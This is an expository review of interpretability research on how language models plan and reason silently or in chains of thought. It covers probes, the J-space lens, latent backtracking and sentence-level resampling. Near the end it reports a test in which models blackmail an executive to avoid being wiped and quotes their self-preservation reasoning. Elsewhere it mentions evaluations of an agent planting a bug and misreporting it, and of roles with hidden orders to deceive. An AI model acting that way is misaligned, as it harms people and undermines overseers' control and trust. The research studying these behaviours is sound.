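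Size alone does not explain why some models show an effect at the newline and others do not, because Llama 3.1 70B shows none and Gemma 2 9B does. Tokenization does not explain it either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and newline into one token while Gemma 3 keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also show no effect. Differences in training might explain it, but outside researchers cannot check because Haiku is proprietary.

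### Information that the model does not use

Ma and Rui's probes could decode the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of every family. But in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the newline almost never changed the rhyme, so the models were not using this information to choose it. The newline may carry the sound only because it attends to the word before it. The vision transformers trained to count objects also contained decodable information that they did not use.

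The gap between decoding information and showing that the model uses it matters most for claims about longer plans, which rely heavily on decoding. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning at a given scale as the ability to decode upcoming content at that scale. They took the activations at a paragraph break in Llama 3.2 3B, inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt, and generated text from it. The generated text averaged 0.43 on a measure of similarity to the original next paragraph, compared with 0.20 for a blank prompt and 0.50 for a prompt that included the paragraph's first five tokens. The activations therefore hold enough information to start a related paragraph, but the experiment does not show that the original run depended on them.

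The same method suggests that this information appears late. Pochinkov and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 9B to write two paragraphs on different topics. The text decoded from its activations had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 just before the paragraph break and 0.48 at the break. Although the prompt specified the second topic, the activations showed little sign of it until the break.

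Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such information affects later text. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probes did fairly well on some models, including Llama 3 8B. But when they replaced the activations at every layer for that token with those from another story, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other story's animal. The models rarely needed to plan the animal in advance, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost any other animal.

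The task also affects how far ahead the activations carry information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mainly carried information about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but carried a comparatively large amount about later steps in path-finding problems.

### Breadcrumbs or preparation

Even when a later step uses the information, the model may not have stored it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to help later too.

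The difference comes from training. A transformer's total loss adds up its prediction errors at every position. Training normally adjusts the computation at position i to reduce the error there and at every later position j:

training signal at position i = effect on error i + effects on errors at all j > i

The second term rewards pre-caching. Wu and colleagues remove it in what they call myopic training, then compare the resulting model's loss with an ordinary model's. The difference, called the myopia gap, measures how much a model gains from preparing for later tokens.

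The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine as each number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it saves a lot of work later. When p is 0.01, the chance that the model will never need a given sine is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The ordinary model computed the sines anyway and reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

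On ordinary language, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But they also found that pre-caching became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B.

Breadcrumbs explain much of the rhyme evidence from open models. Representing the word "fright" is useful as soon as a model reads it, and later passes can use that representation to produce a rhyme. The information at the newline in Qwen3 and Llama 3 is even weaker evidence of planning, because no later step appears to use it.

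The "accountant" result shows that the breadcrumbs hypothesis and latent planning can both be true. The representation of "accountant" fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis because it is useful immediately, helping the model choose "an". It also meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. The two are compatible because Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation does in the trained model, while Wu and colleagues ask why training produced it.

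Haiku's "rabbit" features are a better candidate for pre-caching, since the next word, "His", hardly seems to depend on the rabbit. But the planned word may help a little with predicting even the next word. Injecting "green" changed the opening of the moonlight line from "Illuminating" to "Upon", and people who write couplets often choose their opening words with the rhyme in mind. Changing features in a finished model cannot show whether the "rabbit" features formed because they help predict later words or because they help predict the next one. Testing this would require training a myopic copy of a model that rhymes well and checking whether the features still form.

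## Can a model deliberate without writing its thoughts down?

When a model plans a rhyme, it holds a single result until it needs it. To reason silently, it also has to form a result, use it in a further step and perhaps replace it, all in its activations. The most detailed evidence that a language model can do this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens and the J-space. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

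### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The lens estimates which words a vector partway up the network makes the model more likely to say. Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. If researchers nudge this vector slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at t and, through attention, at every later position t′. For a small nudge the relationship is close to linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix is the Jacobian:

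∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry is how much one number in the final vector changes per unit change in one number in the earlier vector. For example, if raising the third number of h by 0.01 raises the seventh number of the final vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on a thousand samples of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them over positions and samples:

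J_ℓ = average, over prompts and all t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

That leaves one fixed matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and put the result through the model's own last step, where W turns a final vector into a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

They then read the words with the highest scores. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

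An invented example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose that nudging the "spider" direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in 200 of the thousand samples, and raises the score for "eight" by 3 in only the 10 samples that ask about a spider's legs. The average effects are 0.10 and 0.03, so "spider" ranks higher, although the effect on "eight" was larger in the prompts about legs.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W directly to the intermediate vector, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. This works well in late layers and badly in earlier ones. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but in the first half of the network it gave fragments such as "vah".

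Every token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so a mixture of thousands of lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation, including ones that have nothing to do with words. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors in each mixture, usually 25 at most, and no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that these short mixtures can produce, such as three parts "France" plus one part "currency". For any other activation, they take the nearest short mixture as its J-space component and treat the remainder as lying outside the J-space. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

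### What the model can report and hold in mind

The experiments follow global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, credit the original idea to Bernard Baars, and they worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop a version based on neurons. In this theory, many specialised processors in the brain run in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access.

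Gurnee and colleagues derive five properties of the workspace from the theory and test whether the J-space has each one. People can report what is in the workspace, deliberately control its contents, reason with them and reuse them for many tasks. The workspace is also selective, meaning that routine processing runs without it.

To test what the model reports about its own thoughts, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the lens readout just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". This was expected, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says. For a fairer test, they derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging the model's activations on requests such as "Tell me about" a given thing. Only 6–7% of the variance in these vectors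 lay in the J-space, but swapping that part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. When they also held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down, and the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". But a prompt that only mentioned the expression had nearly the same effect, which looks more like an automatic response than control. Similarly, a concept appeared in the J-space about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. The best evidence of control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant.

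### Changing a step in the middle

If the model reasons with the J-space, replacing an intermediate result there should change the model's answer to match. The researchers tested this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number of legs, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

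To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each lens vector the activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(c_swapped − c)

Here V holds the two lens vectors, c is the pair of amounts of each vector in the activation h, and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which recovers those amounts. If h contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 3 units of the "spider" vector and adds 3 of the "ant" vector. Everything else in the activation stays the same. With this swap at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

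If the swap had only disrupted the model, the output could have been any number. The output changed as the account predicts, so this is evidence on the third rung of the ladder. Across 50 two-step prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the predicted answer became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain a little "8", in which case the swap would just insert the answer. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8". The objection that a flexible enough mapping can match any algorithm to any network is also weaker here, because the researchers built the lens from general text and did not adjust it to make the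 swaps succeed.

Arithmetic gives an even more specific prediction. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order as the layers of Opus 4.5 progressed. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers then put the same number, 63, in place of two different intermediate results:

- Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7.
- Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

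The later steps therefore used 63 according to its place in the calculation. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and one short calculation can include both fast and deliberate processing.

The same method changes planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended "morning light", so an earlier word had changed to suit the new rhyme. This experiment adds to the couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku only by using the lens to find the plan. It is also only one example, and the researchers made the swap at every position, so adding "light" as the model chose "morning" may have contributed to that choice.

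To test whether the model reuses one representation of a country for different questions, the researchers replaced its representation of "France" with "China" in several prompts that asked for different facts. According to Anthropic's summary, the model then gave Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan for the capital, language, continent and currency. If the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have changed all four answers. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

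### When the same information is used automatically

Selectivity bears most directly on fast and deliberate processing. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues used tasks that depend on the same piece of information but should use it in different ways. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results varied little across eight passages.

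The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap did not affect. So the lens alone can't show that a model is deliberating, for the same reason a probe can't.

A second test used the length of a line. When the model continues text with regular line breaks, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The researchers exchanged all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties:

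| Task | Numbers in the lens? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | Line breaks in the same place |
| Say how many characters are in the line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, most often | "F" becomes "S" |

The count entered the J-space when the model had to report it or do something unusual with it. This supports the division better than a comparison of easy and hard questions does, because the information is the same in every row. However, the study used only eleven passages and doesn't explain how a task brings information into the J-space.

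### Removing the J-space

The swaps change one concept at a time. To find out what a model can do with hardly any of these representations, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers by setting the activation's projection onto each vector to zero. They kept the vectors for words among the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because removing those might simply have stopped the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

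The intact model answered almost all two-step factual questions like the one about the spider correctly, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the same kind of ablation changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. Where it did change the prediction, the original prediction had often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

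The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks and used the intact Haiku 4.5 as a reference. Twelve of the tasks fell into two groups:

| Result of removing J-space contents | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near that of intact Sonnet 4.5, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
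| Score well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |

The other two used the same school mathematics problems (GSM8K), but one let the model write a chain of thought and the other made it answer at once. Performance held up considerably better with the chain of thought. The researchers' explanation is that the model no longer has to hold intermediate results in the J-space once it has written them down. This connects two of the boundaries between fast and deliberate processing, because a written chain of thought and a reusable internal representation seem to be partly interchangeable ways to store a result.

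The broad pattern fits the division well, but the results on recall are less clear. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The MMLU score is consistent with this, but the TriviaQA score is not, even though many trivia questions need only one fact.

The format of the tasks may explain part of this. The model can choose from a small set of answers or copy from the text it is given in every task in the first row, but has to come up with the answer itself in every task in the second. The battery therefore doesn't separate the effect of reasoning complexity from the effect of having to produce an answer. The maths result suggests that producing an answer isn't the only factor, because a chain of thought makes the model write more text but rely less on the J-space. A cleaner comparison would put one-step and two-step questions in the same open format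 and match them for difficulty.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. If researchers adopt that definition, the finding that automatic tasks survive the ablation becomes circular, because it is true by definition. The finding is informative only when researchers classify the tasks in advance, as they could with the Spanish passages. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

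The preserved scores suggest that the ablation isn't damaging the network in general, but complex tasks may be more fragile than simple ones. In the researchers' related experiment on how models describe experiences, removing J-space contents made Sonnet 4.5's descriptions flat and mechanical, while control perturbations of the same size left them close to normal.

A smaller experiment is harder to explain by fragility, because it deletes one concept and compares two simple tasks. The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. In one task it had to name that country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Over 63 items of this kind, removing the implied concept's vector from the early workspace layers barely affected the first task, but in the second the model failed to avoid the concept about five times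 as often. Removing another concept from the same category caused a much smaller increase in failures. The early J-space representation therefore appears to help the model hold back the obvious answer, which dual-process theories attribute to deliberate thought.

### Training on reflections that the model never writes

If a model reasons silently using representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training.

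The researchers let Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, cut off each attempt at a random point, and added a question there, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They never trained it to carry out the task differently.

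In the first evaluation, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. No one asked the model to reflect. The training reduced its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means an open admission and 1 means presenting the bug as real. After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before the model began its answer. When the researchers removed 176 vectors for such words, the score rose to 0.22, undoing about five-sixths of the improvement. Removing the same vectors from the untrained model left its score at 0.25.

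The second evaluation gave the model professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 vectors raised it to 0.23. Here the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's rise is unrelated to what the training had added.

In this experiment the model learned to activate the concepts during training, whereas in the swap experiments researchers inserted them by hand. The model's better behaviour depended on these concepts. This is evidence that the concepts a model can put into words influence its behaviour in general, even when it doesn't write its thoughts down. It doesn't show that the model reasons in a sequence of steps, since an active "honest" representation could push it towards an admission without any intermediate result.

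### How close is this to the brain's workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two functions that a conscious machine would need. Global availability is the ability to select information and make it available for flexible use. Self-monitoring is the machine's ability to gather information about its own states and reason with it. They conclude that the J-space meets the first condition and shows preliminary signs of the second, and they call the finding a landmark. In their theory, being conscious just means, for a piece of information, that it has entered the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and the evidence about reasoning doesn't depend on the answer.

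The commentary also raised objections, and Anthropic ran new analyses partly in response. The main objection was about ignition. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to trigger a sudden, widespread response or to fade away. The study's first draft had not shown that entry to the J-space works like this.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model artificial inputs that blended two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way up the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but activations outside the J-space also switched, though later and less sharply. It remains unclear whether concepts compete to enter the J-space, as they are thought to do in the brain.

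The workspace also differs in capacity, with about 25 lens vectors active at once, whereas most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several vectors can describe one thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. The answer to a silent sum reached the top of the lens in 95% of trials when the sum was the model's only task, but in 72% when it also had to concentrate on a concept.

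The largest remaining difference is that a forward pass lacks recurrence, the looping activity found in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers can do some of what recurrence does, as they do in the mental arithmetic, but an ordinary model still has to write tokens and read them back to deliberate for longer.

The lens lists active words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts. It is also restricted to single tokens, so the researchers built an extension for longer words from the model's average activations just before it would say them. With this they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the extension sometimes picks up the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

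All these J-space results come from Claude models, and the researchers don't know how the J-space changes with model size. They have released their code and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, an interactive version for open models. Others can use these to test whether the ablation has the same selective effect in other models.

### Backtracking in a model that loops

Some models have recurrence built in. A latent reasoning model repeatedly updates its hidden state before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs over and over, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction:

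h_i = R(h_{i−1})

p_i = softmax(C(h_i))

R is the repeated block, C is the output stage and p_i is the prediction after i repetitions. With 30 repetitions, the state passes through 2 + (4 × 30) + 2 = 124 layers. Because training varied the number of repetitions, the output stage can decode the state after any repetition. Each p_i is the answer the model would give if it stopped there, so no separate lens or probe is needed.

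The researchers gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 random orders. The model typically began with the probability spread over the options, then favoured one, and then either stayed with it or changed. Asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Its predictions took 54% more steps to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Cui and Ye say that unrelated options shortened exploration by 54%, but their own measure gives a reduction of about 35%, since 1/1.54 is 0.65.

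In the opening phase, called exploration, probability is spread evenly across the candidates. A model that hadn't worked anything out yet would produce the same spread, so this phase alone doesn't show that the model was considering them. The reversals are more interesting. A reversal counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three steps, and a different option later led for at least three steps and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances with plausible options.

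Instances with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. Cui and Ye don't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of backtracks, so a 34-point gap would put accuracy on the other instances at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative difference would put it at about 39% (52/1.34), which is much more plausible.

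Either way, the gap doesn't show that backtracking helps, because the instances in which the model changes course may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the rest could include many questions on which the model never settles on an answer or is confidently wrong from the start. The right comparison is between the model's answer just before a reversal and its final answer on the same instance.

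The published figures partly address this. In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. It abandoned the second-closest in 22% and the least similar in 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, based on four options. But the three shares cover only wrong answers and add up to 100%, so the appropriate chance rate is one in three. The model still abandons the closest wrong answer far more often than that, as it would if it started with a superficial match and then corrected it. It would also do so if the closest wrong answer were simply the most common early favourite.

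If the three shares cover every backtrack, the model never switched away from a correct answer. Reversals would then have raised its accuracy in these cases from 0% to 52%, compared with 33% if it had switched at random to one of the other three options. That would be good evidence that reversals help. If Cui and Ye left out switches away from correct answers, the true benefit could be much smaller. Reporting how often the model moved from right to wrong, as well as from wrong to right, would show which is true.

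Even a clear benefit would not establish how the reversal happens. The model may form a tentative answer, detect a problem with it and revise it, which would be deliberate processing. Or two processes may run in parallel, one quick and superficial and the other slower and more accurate, with the slower one eventually determining the answer. The sequence of predictions would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers could patch in the state from a run that favoured another option, so that the early favourite changes, and see whether the later steps respond to the change.

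## Which steps of a written chain of thought change the answer?

Most reasoning models get their extra steps of computation by writing text, rather than by repeating a block as Huginn does. Anyone can read and edit this part of the computation. A long chain of thought is still hard to follow as a computation, because every token depends on all the tokens before it and much of the text may not affect the answer.

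*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain into sentences. A sentence usually has one function, whereas a single token such as "of" rarely has a function that a person could name, and a paragraph can mix a plan, several multiplications and a second thought. The chains in the study averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. The researchers had another language model sort the sentences into eight categories. The largest were calculation (33%), recalling facts (20%), planning (16%) and managing uncertainty (14%), which includes backtracking.

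The end of a sentence is also a good place to intervene. The text up to that point fully determines the activations at earlier positions, so researchers can restart the model from the text alone without losing information. They can then generate many continuations and see which answers the model reaches.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek with 14 billion parameters. An early version of the study used 10 competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. For every sentence, the researchers generated 100 rollouts (runs of the model) from just after the sentence and 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place.

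Often the model writes nearly the same sentence again, which says little about what the sentence does. The researchers therefore keep only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning, judged by a numerical measure of similarity. Counterfactual importance compares the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL( answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept )

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

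D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of rollouts with a sentence and in 30% without it, and all other answers count as one. The importance is

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20) = −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583

If the sentence had instead lowered the share from 80% to 30%, the score would be 0.534. Both numbers are positive, so the score measures how much a sentence matters but not whether it helped.

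Planning and uncertainty-management sentences consistently scored higher than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems. The researchers call sentences with outsized influence "thought anchors". The pattern may not extend far beyond mathematics. In an informal five-day project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the anchors were mostly recalled facts.

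One of the mathematics problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. Expected accuracy falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rises sharply when the model suggests converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so the number needs 19 bits. The researchers list five alternative sentences that the model wrote at this point. Two led to the right answer, including one that also proposed converting to decimal, and three led to a wrong one.

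### Why a necessary calculation can score low

An older test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations had the largest effect on the answer. The test did not detect the turning point in the binary-digits problem.

Forcing an answer measures what the model can conclude from the text so far, and a calculation adds to that directly. Resampling instead measures the answer the model will reach if it continues. By the time the model writes that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216, the plan to convert the number is already in place. If researchers remove that sentence, the model might start with the smallest power of 16 instead, but it will probably reach 393,216 a few sentences later, so the removal barely changes the answer even though the conversion needs the product. In this chain, the model also did the whole conversion twice,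 the second time as a check.

In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up presented at ICLR 2026, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) try to remove a sentence's content permanently. Whenever a similar sentence reappears, they resample again from that point. The number of interventions needed is the original sentence's resilience. They then calculate its counterfactual++ importance using only rollouts in which the content never returns.

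Keeping only the rollouts that never return to a calculation deals with recomputation but introduces a selection problem. These rollouts are unusual, and some may have switched to another method or gone wrong elsewhere, so their answers could differ for reasons other than the missing result.

### Which sentences later ones attend to

Resampling treats the model as a black box, but Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of important sentences in its attention. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate this attention on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. The same heads tended to score highly on different problems,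 with a correlation of 0.67 between heads' scores on one half of the problems and their scores on the other.

Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences, and very little to calculations. This broadly fits the resampling results, but the agreement is modest for individual sentences, with an average correlation of 0.22 between the attention a sentence receives from these heads and its effect on later sentences. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive.

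To test whether the heads matter, the researchers disabled some of the model's 1,920 heads and compared the damage with that from disabling other heads in the same layers:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

The difference is statistically significant only when 512 heads are removed, which is more than a quarter of the total. Receiver heads seem to contribute more than the average head, but the experiment doesn't isolate a small mechanism that reasoning depends on.

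The third method blocks attention to one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and measures how much the predictions change in each later sentence. Because the rest of the text stays the same, this is meant to capture only direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The two methods' results had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The model was not trained with attention blocked in this way, so the blocking may itself disturb the predictions.

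In the binary-digits chain, this method links the decision to check the 20-bit answer with both the later result of 19 bits and the eventual explanation about leading zeros. It also links the 19-bit result with the question of why the two answers differ. The model kept an intermediate result in its text, found a conflict with it and revised it. This is deliberate processing as defined here, but the example is a single chain that the researchers chose as an illustration.

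### Trees and graphs

A set of rollouts forms a tree. In *ThoughtProbe* (2025), the question is the root and each reasoning step is a node, so every path from the root to a leaf is a complete chain with its own answer. Resampling at a sentence lets us compare the answers beneath different branches of that tree.

A graph instead shows how the sentences of one chain depend on each other. Bogdan and colleagues draw an arrow from sentence S to a later sentence F and weight it by

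importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced)

where F counts as appearing if the rollout contains a sentence close to it in meaning. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The calculation 187 − 98 = 89 raised the probability of the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. That doubt in turn raised the probability that the model would go through its steps again by 0.32. The chain still ended in a wrong answer (the true difference is 90). So a calculation can redirect the reasoning when its result looks suspicious, although calculations score low on average.

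In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues build a causal model of a chain with less computation. They estimate how each part affects the log probability of later parts. The number of forward passes required grows in proportion to the number of parts. This method describes dependencies in the chain that the language model wrote, but it doesn't show which other chains the language model might have written.

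### Why one chain is not enough

The same prompt can lead a model to different actions in different runs, so Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should explain the distribution of chains rather than a single sample. In their main example, a test, a model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

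A self-preservation sentence in a chain of thought that ends in blackmail may not be the motive, because such sentences had little measured effect on the outcome. The researchers took 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to eliminate, disappearing after roughly one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would equal a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two possible outcomes near 50% each. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

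This is good evidence that the models did not need to state the motive in order to act, but much weaker evidence that they had no such motive. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, and silent reasoning about them could have the same effect even if the model never wrote a sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't regard it as definitive. Plans were also more important than other categories only on the counterfactual++ measure, since ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every category.

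### Edits that the model would not write

The same study tested whether inserted sentences could steer a model away from blackmail or, in a related scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical considerations or pointed to alternatives. Some were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. These were handwritten or taken from another model or from the same model in another context. The on-policy sentences came from resampling the model at that point and selecting continuations with the intended meaning.

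Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar sentence triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

The text just after the insertion supports this only in part. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect 25% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled ones. But the plan shifted about as often after handwritten sentences (65%) as after resampled ones (67%). If the models do override handwritten sentences, they must often do it later in the chain. Sentences a model produces itself may also refer more closely to the situation, so their content could explain some of the difference.

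Longer passages from another model can have a large effect. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's chain. As little as 20% of the chain was enough for a weaker model to solve problems it previously could not. A long opening can set up an approach and develop it, whereas the surrounding reasoning can override a single inserted sentence.

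### Gradual influence and sudden commitment

Researchers often use hints to test faithfulness, and Macar and colleagues used them to find out where in a chain of thought a hint takes effect. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the remark made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, ran the model 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The method resembles activation patching but transfers text instead of activations.

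The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the chain of thought. If one sentence had carried the hint's influence, the share would have jumped at that sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

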